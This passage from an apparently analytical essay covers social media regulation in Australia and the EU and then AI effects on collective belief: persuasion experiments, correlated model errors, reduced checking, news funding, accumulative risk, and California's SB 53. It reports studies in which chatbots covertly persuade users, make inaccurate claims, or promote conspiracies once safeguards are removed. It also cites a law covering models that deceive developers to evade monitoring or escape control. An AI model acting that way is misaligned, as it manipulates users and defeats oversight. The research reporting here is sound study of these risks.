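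The platforms had more allies against the misinformation bill than against the age limit. News companies, churches, barristers and free speech campaigners all feared that the bill would restrict their own speech, and supporters of various campaigns sent the Senate 22,000 submissions. News publishers had less reason to defend the platforms against the age limit, especially after Meta announced in March 2024 that it would stop paying them for news. Children stood to lose most from the age limit, and they cannot vote. The two cases differed in how well the other groups that stood to lose could organise, which fits Mancur Olson's theory better than an explanation based only on the companies' wealth.

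The victims' age probably also mattered because most people think a 12-year-old can't meaningfully agree to a risk, much as a non-smoker in a smoky bar hasn't agreed to one. Adults choose which posts to read, and many would resent a government that tried to protect them from misleading ones.

### What the ban has done

The ban took effect on 10 December 2025. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) that platforms had closed about 4.7 million accounts within days, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 16. Many children had several accounts or had stopped using some. By early March, companies had acted against another 310,000, according to Biometric Update's *Australian government not posturing with SMMA enforcement efforts* (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media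 ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reported that Meta alone had removed 1,536,000 by December 2026.

Surveys of children show a smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares survey answers from just before the ban with those from about 1,000 parents and children in March and April 2026. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The share using any social media platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, as Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) noted.

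Evasion was easy. Half the children who still had an account said that the platform had not yet asked their age, 18 percent said that it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37 percent had listed their age as 16 or over. Few used software that disguises their location. Most children reported little or no change in wellbeing, and 65 percent thought the ban had made no difference to them. The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23 to 33 percent. But fewer children agreed that most people their age use social media (74 percent, down from 85), and fewer thought that those without it were missing out.

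The survey has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the ban's effects from those of a new school year or other changes over the summer. Three months of partial enforcement is also a poor test of whether keeping children off social media improves their mental health. The law has reduced exposure a little, but nobody knows yet whether this has helped children.

The government responded with a plan to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars, and the regulator said in August that enforcement action was likely, according to MLex (2026). In November the High Court heard two constitutional challenges. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, says the law takes away young people's implied right to political communication. Reddit called the law a "profound restriction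 on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The government's lawyer described it as a modest and justified limit on political expression. The free-speech argument also applies to the ban, but it did not stop parliament from passing it.

### Age limits in other countries

*The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) counted more than 60 countries that were formally considering age restrictions by October 2026, and eleven that had passed or implemented them: Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Only seven had a ban in operation. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to carry out the required identity checks. Perrino thinks most governments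 prefer rules that make platforms safer by design. He cites Canada's Safe Social Media Act as one alternative to a ban, and notes that Estonia, Mexico and South Africa oppose or have ruled out a full ban.

A popular proposal can stall, as one did in France. The National Assembly voted in January 2026 to keep children under 15 off social media, but nine months later France was not among Perrino's eleven countries. The European Commission has since proposed an EU KIDS Act that would ban social media for children under 13, restrict it for those under 15, and override national plans in all 27 member states.

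The rapid spread of these proposals fits the claim that harms with visible victims move legislators sooner, and some legislatures have already extended the idea to chatbots that talk with minors. But the spread is also partly due to copying, because once Australia had written a law, other governments could adopt or adapt it. John Kingdon similarly argued that when a policy window opens, people with a proposal ready have an advantage. Perrino also finds that politics and national security motivated some of the restrictions, so the list overstates how many governments acted to protect children's mental health.

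### The evidence for each harm

If scientists had much better evidence about teenagers' mental health than about political belief, the proof view could explain why age limits came first. Experiments that measured both are the best way to compare the evidence.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with about 1,700 American Facebook users. Some were paid roughly $100 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and were compared with users who kept theirs. Those who left became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of wellbeing. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ, and an effect of 0.2 is conventionally small.) Their views on political issues became less polarised, by 0.16 standard deviations, but they also knew less about the news,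 by 0.19. Both political effects were larger than the effect on wellbeing, but only the fall in polarisation was an improvement.

A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election, with Meta's cooperation. Researchers randomly assigned 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for either six weeks or one. Compared with the one-week groups, the six-week groups reported a better emotional state, by 0.06 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.04 on Instagram. The gain on Instagram seemed to come mainly from women under 25. Effects on polarisation and on trust in the election were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who left Facebook knew less general news and were perhaps less likely to believe false stories.

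Three other experiments in the 2020 project changed what people saw. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically similar sources by about a third for 23,377 users over three months. None of their eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual feed with posts in chronological order and found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. In another trial they removed reshared posts, and people knew less about the news as a result. Critics later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in these studies may have contained less misinformation than usual.

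Newer work on X has found clearer effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users during the 2024 campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). After ten days, users' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, a change that had taken roughly three years among Americans generally. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, reports an experiment with about 5,000 American users in 2023. After seven weeks, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one had moved towards conservative positions on several issues. People who switched the algorithm off did not move back, apparently because they still followed the accounts it had introduced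 them to.

The evidence on mental health is also disputed. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in wellbeing. Such surveys cannot show cause, and their average may hide serious harm to a minority. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found stronger evidence by comparing American colleges that got Facebook earlier with those that got it later, between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

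In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments on social media and mental health and found an average effect size of about 0.09, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* did much to popularise age limits, replied with a colleague that very short experiments lower the average because people feel worse in their first days without social media. Either way, most of the participants were adults, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about the children the laws concern.

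An effect of 0.06 is small for any one person. But if 10 percent of a population were depressed, improving everyone's mood by that much would reduce the share to about 9 percent, or 10,000 fewer depressed people per million. A comparable shift in political belief could decide a close election. The small size of these effects doesn't justify ignoring either harm, and it gives no reason, on the proof view, to expect faster action on mental health.

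Almost everyone agrees that less depression is better, but people disagree about whether a shift towards conservative opinions is a harm. The loss of news knowledge in these experiments also suggests that Facebook was informing people as well as dividing them. Better data would settle how much a feed changes opinions, but people would still disagree about whether the government should object.

### The jury trials of 2026

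American plaintiffs have proved harm to individual teenagers. Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the plaintiffs' lawyers blamed product design, such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, by then a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms in childhood. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the $6 million award. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

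The plaintiff's lawyers could not have won the Los Angeles case with statistics alone. If depression falls from 10 to 9 percent when people leave a platform, the relative risk is about 1.1, and about nine in ten depressed users would have been depressed anyway. The lawyers instead relied on one woman's history. Jurors in California can find a company liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even when there were other causes.

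Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns Meta's opponents to think about what they are celebrating. A common objection to these cases is that an endless feed harms nobody if the posts are dull, so a penalty for the feed is partly a penalty for speech. If appeal courts agree, the verdicts may be overturned.

People whose political beliefs a feed has distorted have no similar route to a jury. They have no diagnosis, and many would deny that anything had happened to them. When false political claims lead to a large payment, the money goes to an identifiable victim. Fox News paid the voting-machine company Dominion $787.5 million in 2023 to settle a defamation suit over false claims about the 2020 election, but the viewers who had believed those claims received nothing.

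### The European Union's Digital Services Act

Europe regulated platforms' effects on political debate before it proposed an age limit. The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in October 2022, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, to assess every year the risks their services create. These include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The assessments also cover illegal content, fundamental rights, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing. Companies must then take reasonable measures against the risks they find.

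Independent auditors check each company's compliance once a year. Researchers approved by a national regulator can demand internal data to study these risks, under detailed rules that came into force in October 2025. Users must be able to choose a feed that does not rely on profiling them, and platforms must keep a public archive of advertisements. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

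The EU therefore passed a rule on a diffuse epistemic harm without first proving that harm, and did so despite well-funded opposition. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, estimated in 2021 that digital companies were spending €97 million a year on lobbying EU institutions. The Act probably raised fewer fears of censorship than Australia's bill because nobody has to define misinformation to apply it. A company must consider how its service affects elections, but the Act does not make false statements illegal. A voluntary code on disinformation, which the Commission recognised as part of this system in 2025, comes closer to judging content.

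The first binding law came four and a half years after the Commission's expert group on fake news reported in March 2018. It began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Nobody has shown that it has reduced exposure to misleading material, so the second lag has no end date yet.

The Act's enforcement looks more like the familiar pattern. In December 2024, eleven days after Romania's court annulled the presidential election, the Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok had handled risks to elections. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for a misleading blue badge for paying users, a poor advertising archive, and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. All three affect people's ability to find things out, and none required an official to judge a political claim. Weeks later the US State Department barred five Europeans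 from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American companies to censor. They were Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Act, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

Much of the enforcement work in 2026 dealt with children, fraud and illegal content. Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose head was on the American list, singles out children's safety and addictive design. In November the EU told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). On 3 December, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reported another demand, this time on Meta.

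The same day, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, which had appeared billions of times in the EU. The Commission did not have to trace any particular victim's losses to Meta, because it argued that the company had analysed the risk badly and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual assessments. Officials could use the same method for civic discourse, since they would be judging a company's precautions and not its users' opinions. But they would have to decide what counts as an adequate precaution without an agreed measure of the damage to political debate, whereas scams have an agreed definition and losses in euros.

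### What each view expected

The five views make different predictions about these two harms, and the Australian and European cases test them in different ways.

| View | What it led one to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A rule for teenagers once bereaved parents spoke up, and none on misinformation without a focusing event | The age limit passed after such a campaign. The false naming of a student after the 2024 Sydney killings did not save the misinformation bill, and the EU acted without a single decisive event |
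| Organised interests | The platforms would block both rules, or whichever threatened them more | They lost on the age limit and in Europe. The misinformation bill failed when news companies, churches and lawyers also opposed it |
| Proof of cause | Both rules would wait, because scientists dispute both harms and the measured effects are small | Australia's age limit and the EU's duties both came first. Proof mattered more in the Los Angeles trial, which concerned one person |
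| Justified restraint | A bill that defined falsehood would stall, while rules that apply whatever people say would pass | This fits Australia's two bills and the EU's Act best, though opponents of the age limit also call it a restriction on speech |
| Doubt that the pattern holds | No consistent order between the two harms | Australia regulated harm to teenagers first. The EU covered both in one law in 2022, but much of its enforcement in 2026 concerned children and fraud |

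## What AI does to collective belief

Social media feeds mostly choose among posts that people have written, whereas an AI chatbot writes the answer itself. A handful of companies supply the models that answer hundreds of millions of people every week. This could change what a society believes in at least five ways. Chatbots can persuade the people they talk to, give millions of people the same wrong answer, narrow the range of answers people come across, weaken their habit of checking, and draw readers and income away from organisations that do original reporting.

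Researchers have measured persuasion far better than the other four effects, because it happens to one person at a time and a survey can capture it. The others mostly affect how people's beliefs relate to one another, so an experiment that scores each participant separately can miss them entirely.

### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can answer each objection with several new claims in seconds, while a person has to remember the facts and type them out. This seems to account for most of the chatbot's advantage in persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the average conversation moved people 9.4 points further than a control group that had no such conversation.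 The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because the developer had trained them differently after the initial training. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The number of claims mattered much more, and each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 percent of claims were wrong, compared with 16 percent on average. The false claims don't seem to have made these set-ups more persuasive, because a model instructed to invent facts did no better than one without those instructions. More likely, accuracy fell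 because a model that makes more claims runs out of good ones.

A second experiment, which Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, tested whether chatbots could change support for presidential candidates. Before the 2024 election, the researchers randomly matched 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), the shift was about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of it remained a month later. Political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one point. A similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of more than ten points, presumably because fewer people had made up their minds. Chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made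 more inaccurate claims in the United States, Canada and Poland, although all the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the researchers recorded how people said they would vote, not how they voted.

The AI also beat skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were each paid for about eight hours of preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had had extra coaching. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers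 contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through a political argument, but few people ask a chatbot for one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people don't ask for a political argument.

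Researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

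The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, those shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded.

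Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time, which counts somewhat against the expectation that small influences accumulate. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment covered one issue for two months, on a service that participants had known for a few weeks and knew was part of a study. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to favour a view, or slant many topics a little instead of one. A small effect can also matter in a close election, as the estimates for Fox News in 2000 suggest. Still, this is the most realistic test so far, and it suggests that the large effects in paid surveys are a poor guide to how chatbots affect political opinion in daily life.

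### Correcting false beliefs, and planting them

The same skill can make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants (472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second) held some conspiracy theory about the event. Talking with an AI that argued against the theory reduced belief in it by about 7 points out of 100, compared with a conversation about something else. A written list of the known facts reduced belief less.

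This is encouraging because little was known about either gunman's motives at the time. After the Trump shooting, the AI relied less on evidence and more on advising people to wait for it. The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the AI were less likely to believe in a cover-up of a second attempt on his life. After the Kirk experiment, people who had talked to the AI were no less likely than others to suspect a conspiracy behind a shooting at a Michigan church, though they scored slightly lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

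People seem to have no built-in protection against an AI that argues for a falsehood. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. With the model's safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. GPT-4o with its standard safeguards shifted belief by about as much in each direction. Participants rated the chatbot as more informative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it.

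A one-sentence instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the model's ability to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to debunk them stayed much the same. A newer model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy. Telling people that the AI had deceived them, and having it rebut its own claims, left them believing the theory less than they had at the start, but outside an experiment nobody tells users which claims were false.

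In all these studies, each person's score could go up or down, and the researchers averaged the scores. Averages cannot show whether people make the same errors.

### The same error, repeated

AI assistants make a lot of mistakes about the news. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. For the report, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31 percent had serious problems with sources, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* gives Gemini's rate of significant problems as 76 percent, mostly because of its sourcing. It also reports that 7 percent of people who follow news online,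 and 15 percent of those under 25, used assistants for it.

The tests ran in June and July 2025, so they describe models that companies have since replaced, and The Sofia Globe's *AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time* noted that the results were already better than those of a BBC test earlier that year. The graders worked for organisations that compete with the assistants. How bad 45 percent is would also be hard to judge without grading newspaper articles or search results by the same criteria. The most important gap for collective belief, though, is that an error rate does not show whether different users get the same error, which matters more than the rate itself.

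If every member of a group repeats one adviser, the group is only as reliable as that adviser, but its judgment weakens even when far fewer members do so. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, and each independently has a 55 percent chance of being right. On average about 550 vote correctly, and the majority is right 99.9 percent of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general version of this result in 1785.

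Now an AI arrives that is right 80 percent of the time, and some of the 1,001 adopt its answer:

| People who follow the AI | Average individual accuracy | Majority right when the AI is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | (no followers) | 99.9% |
| 50 | 56% | 93% | 98.6% |
| 91 | 57% | 50% | 90% |
| 150 | 59% | 1% | 80% |
| 500 | 67% | 0% | 80% |

The majority is practically always right when the AI is right, but a mistaken AI makes all its followers vote wrong. If 91 people follow a mistaken AI instead of judging for themselves, the group loses about 50 correct votes. The expected number of correct votes falls from about 550 to 500, and the vote becomes a coin toss. Once 150 people, 15 percent of the group, follow the AI, the majority gives the AI's answer.

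Every follower has a better chance of being right than before, and everyone else has the same chance, so nobody could show in court that the AI had made their judgment worse. But the group used to get one question in a thousand wrong and now gets one in five wrong. If the AI's mistakes were independent from user to user, five hundred followers who were each right 80 percent of the time would make the majority even more reliable than it was.

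### When the example fails

The example depends on four assumptions, and each can fail in a way that favours the AI.

1. People's mistakes are independent. In reality people share newspapers, friends and prejudices. Suppose that on 30 percent of questions some widely shared misconception makes each person right only 45 percent of the time, and that on the other 70 percent they are right 59 percent of the time. Average accuracy is still 55 percent, but the majority is now right only about 70 percent of the time. With 500 people following the AI, it would be right 80 percent of the time, and the group would gain.
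2. Each person is right more often than not. If each were right only 45 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong 99.9 percent of the time, and almost any decent AI would help.
3. The group is large. Among eleven people who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right 63 percent of the time. If five of them follow the AI, the figure is 80 percent.
4. Followers copy the answer without checking it, and the majority's view decides the matter. Many decisions depend on experts or committees, and a few people who know the answer can sometimes persuade the rest.

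The most important caveat is that society was never a thousand independent minds, even before AI, so the fall from 99.9 to 80 percent is the worst case, not a forecast. The loss occurs only where people used to form their views independently and now rely on the same source. On technical questions, where most people never had any independent information, following a good AI is probably an improvement.

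### A narrower range of answers

An obvious remedy is to have several AIs. Suppose the 500 followers divide equally among five models, each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. The majority is then right 94 percent of the time, because usually no more than two models are wrong at once, and the independent voters supply the remaining votes needed for a correct majority.

The models' errors are correlated, however. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had the most similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This is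 not surprising, since companies train their models on much the same text. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also warn of a monoculture in which a dominant model's subtle flaws turn up everywhere.

When a question has no single correct answer, the danger is that people stop encountering the less common answers. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had sent to chatbots. In one test, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Almost all of the 1,250 answers were variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

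This shows that models resemble one another, but not that their users do. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) came closer to showing that in an experiment where about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be better, and the least creative writers gained the most, but those stories were also more alike than the ones people wrote alone. Each writer had a reason to use the AI, even though readers as a group got less variety. The study covered only fiction, and nobody knows whether the same thing is happening to opinions about politics or health. A proper test would need to track how much people's answers vary across a population for years, and compare places that had adopted assistants with places that had not.

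Some narrowing of belief may be good. A population is better informed if people stop believing that vaccines contain microchips or that the Moon landings were faked. Variety helps a group when the different views are based on different evidence. A regulator cannot tell from the number of views whether a population has lost useful variety, and American courts saw the same difficulty in measuring diversity on television.

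### The habit of checking

Search engines used to return a list of pages, and users had to decide which to trust, whereas a chatbot gives one fluent answer. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such systems are dangerous partly because they succeed at "making evaluation optional". Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliability itself is the problem, because the more often the answers are right, the less reason anyone has to understand why, and a society in which few people understand the reasons for their beliefs will find it harder to produce new knowledge. Both works are philosophical and do not measure whether people check less.

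The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Some of the gap between 8 and 15 percent may exist because Google shows summaries mainly for simple questions that need no further reading. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and found that those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output. Trust may make people careless, or people may trust the AI on tasks where they have little to check.

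People also seem poor at noticing errors without looking them up. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims and asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The share of false claims was barely correlated with this suspicion (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

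A slow decline in checking could matter, as the example of the 1,001 voters shows. Suppose that 500 of them consult the AI, and that when it is wrong, each has some independent chance of spotting the mistake and voting correctly. If that chance is 60 percent, the majority is practically always right. At 45 percent it is right about half the time, and at 30 percent it is practically always wrong. As the chance falls from 90 percent to 60, the group's decisions hardly get worse, so nobody would have much reason to worry. Nearly all of the loss of accuracy happens between about 55 percent and 35.

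The same figures are a reason for optimism, because followers don't need to catch most errors for the group to do well. They can also use AI to catch errors, since a second assistant with different weaknesses could check the first. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026), by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, suggests that people who use a chatbot need not learn less than they would by searching for themselves. None of these studies followed the same people long enough to show whether they lose skills.

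### Income for original reporting

AI assistants can summarise the news only if somebody has reported it. A reader who is satisfied with the summary doesn't need to visit the newspaper's website, where the newspaper would have earned money from advertising or persuaded them to subscribe.

Suppose an investigation into a city's water supply costs $20,000 and each visit to the article earns the newspaper two cents. If 1.2 million people read it, the newspaper earns $24,000, which covers the cost. If a third of them read an AI summary instead, it earns only $16,000. At first nobody is worse informed, because the summary's readers still learn the main facts. But the newspaper will probably not pay for the next investigation, and then neither its readers nor the AI's users will learn what it would have shown. The people harmed are those who drink the water, and they won't know there was anything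 to report.

The Pew figures suggest that the first step is happening. In the broadcasters' test, 31 percent of the answers had missing, misleading or wrong attributions, which make readers even less likely to go to the original. AI companies do pay some publishers. News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that its own *Wall Street Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years. Large publishers with famous archives can negotiate such deals, but local newspapers mostly can't. News companies are also using AI to cut their costs. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 percent of American news articles.

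The later steps are much less certain. American newspapers were losing advertising to Craigslist, Google and Facebook long before chatbots, so it will be hard to say how many closures AI caused. The Pew study counted clicks but not income, reporters' jobs or stories that nobody wrote. The evidence that lost reporting does damage comes from other research, such as that on crime coverage at Sinclair's stations.

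### Whether gradual harms can add up to a catastrophe

So far, each of these mechanisms seems to cause moderate, patchy damage. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that moderate damage can still lead to an existential catastrophe, usually defined as one from which humanity could never recover. Most writers imagine that AI would cause such a catastrophe in one sudden event, such as a takeover by a machine far more intelligent than people. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view. On her accumulative view, smaller harms that people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy build up until they pass a critical threshold.

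She treats a society as a set of connected systems, such as its economy, politics and security, that normally help one another recover. AI-driven manipulation, insecure computer networks, surveillance, lost jobs and weakened rights each damage one system a little. The damage then spreads, because a government that nobody trusts is worse at handling an economic crisis, and people in an economic crisis are easier to manipulate. Eventually the society collapses after an ordinary shock that it would once have survived.

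Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote an influential book on existential risk, defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes any combination of events that is merely bad in sum. By that definition, gradual erosion alone would not be a catastrophe. This does not settle much, because Kasirzadeh's scenario also has a final shock, and Ord can treat the years of erosion before it as factors that raise the risk. Both could then accept that the erosion can matter, though they would still disagree about how much attention it deserves.

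A better objection is that small harms usually fade or get repaired, so they never reach the dangerous threshold. Suppose AI adds one point of error to public opinion every month, on some agreed scale, and people correct a fifth of the existing error each month. The total levels off at five points (1 ÷ 0.2), where the monthly correction equals the monthly addition. If the threshold is eight points, the society never reaches it, however long the process continues. Lead in the blood worked in a similar way, and fell quickly once people took in less of it.

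The evidence on persuasion supports this objection. Most of the effect in the debaters' study had faded within ten months, and Velez and colleagues saw no clear build-up over eight weeks. Slow damage also gives people time to notice and respond, unlike a sudden takeover. A catastrophe has to be permanent to count as existential, and even a badly misinformed society usually still has libraries, rival countries and people who disagree.

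Kasirzadeh's best answer is that AI may also slow the correction of errors. If people correct only a tenth of the error each month, because they check less and fewer reporters are investigating, the total rises to ten points and passes the threshold, even though AI adds no more error than before. On this account, persuasion is the least worrying of the five mechanisms, and the two that weaken correction, less checking and less reporting, deserve the most attention. They are also among the least studied. The rate at which opinions drifted back in the persuasion experiments doesn't show how fast this correction would be, because the participants spent those months among friends, newspapers and other sources that the AI conversations had not influenced. Nobody has measured how quickly people recover from an error when most of their sources share it.

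## Which AI harms the law covers, and what each view predicts next

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union passed their main laws on advanced AI without waiting for such measurements. Most of these laws cover harms that have a date, a death toll or a victim who can complain. The few that address what people believe mostly concern election campaigns or where a picture came from.

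### Laws against catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

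Almost everything in the Act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers cases where a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in "a single incident". During that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

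Suppose a popular chatbot gives slightly wrong advice about heart medicine, and 300 of its users die each year as a result, one at a time. That is six times the Act's threshold of 50 deaths, but the Act would not treat it as a catastrophe, because the deaths don't happen in a single incident and bad advice is not on the list of conduct. A slow change in what people believe is even further outside the definition, since it may injure nobody and damage no property.

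The Act covers some kinds of deception. Theft by false pretence is one of the listed crimes. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false statements about that risk. But the Act does not cover a model that misleads the public, unless it does so to steal.

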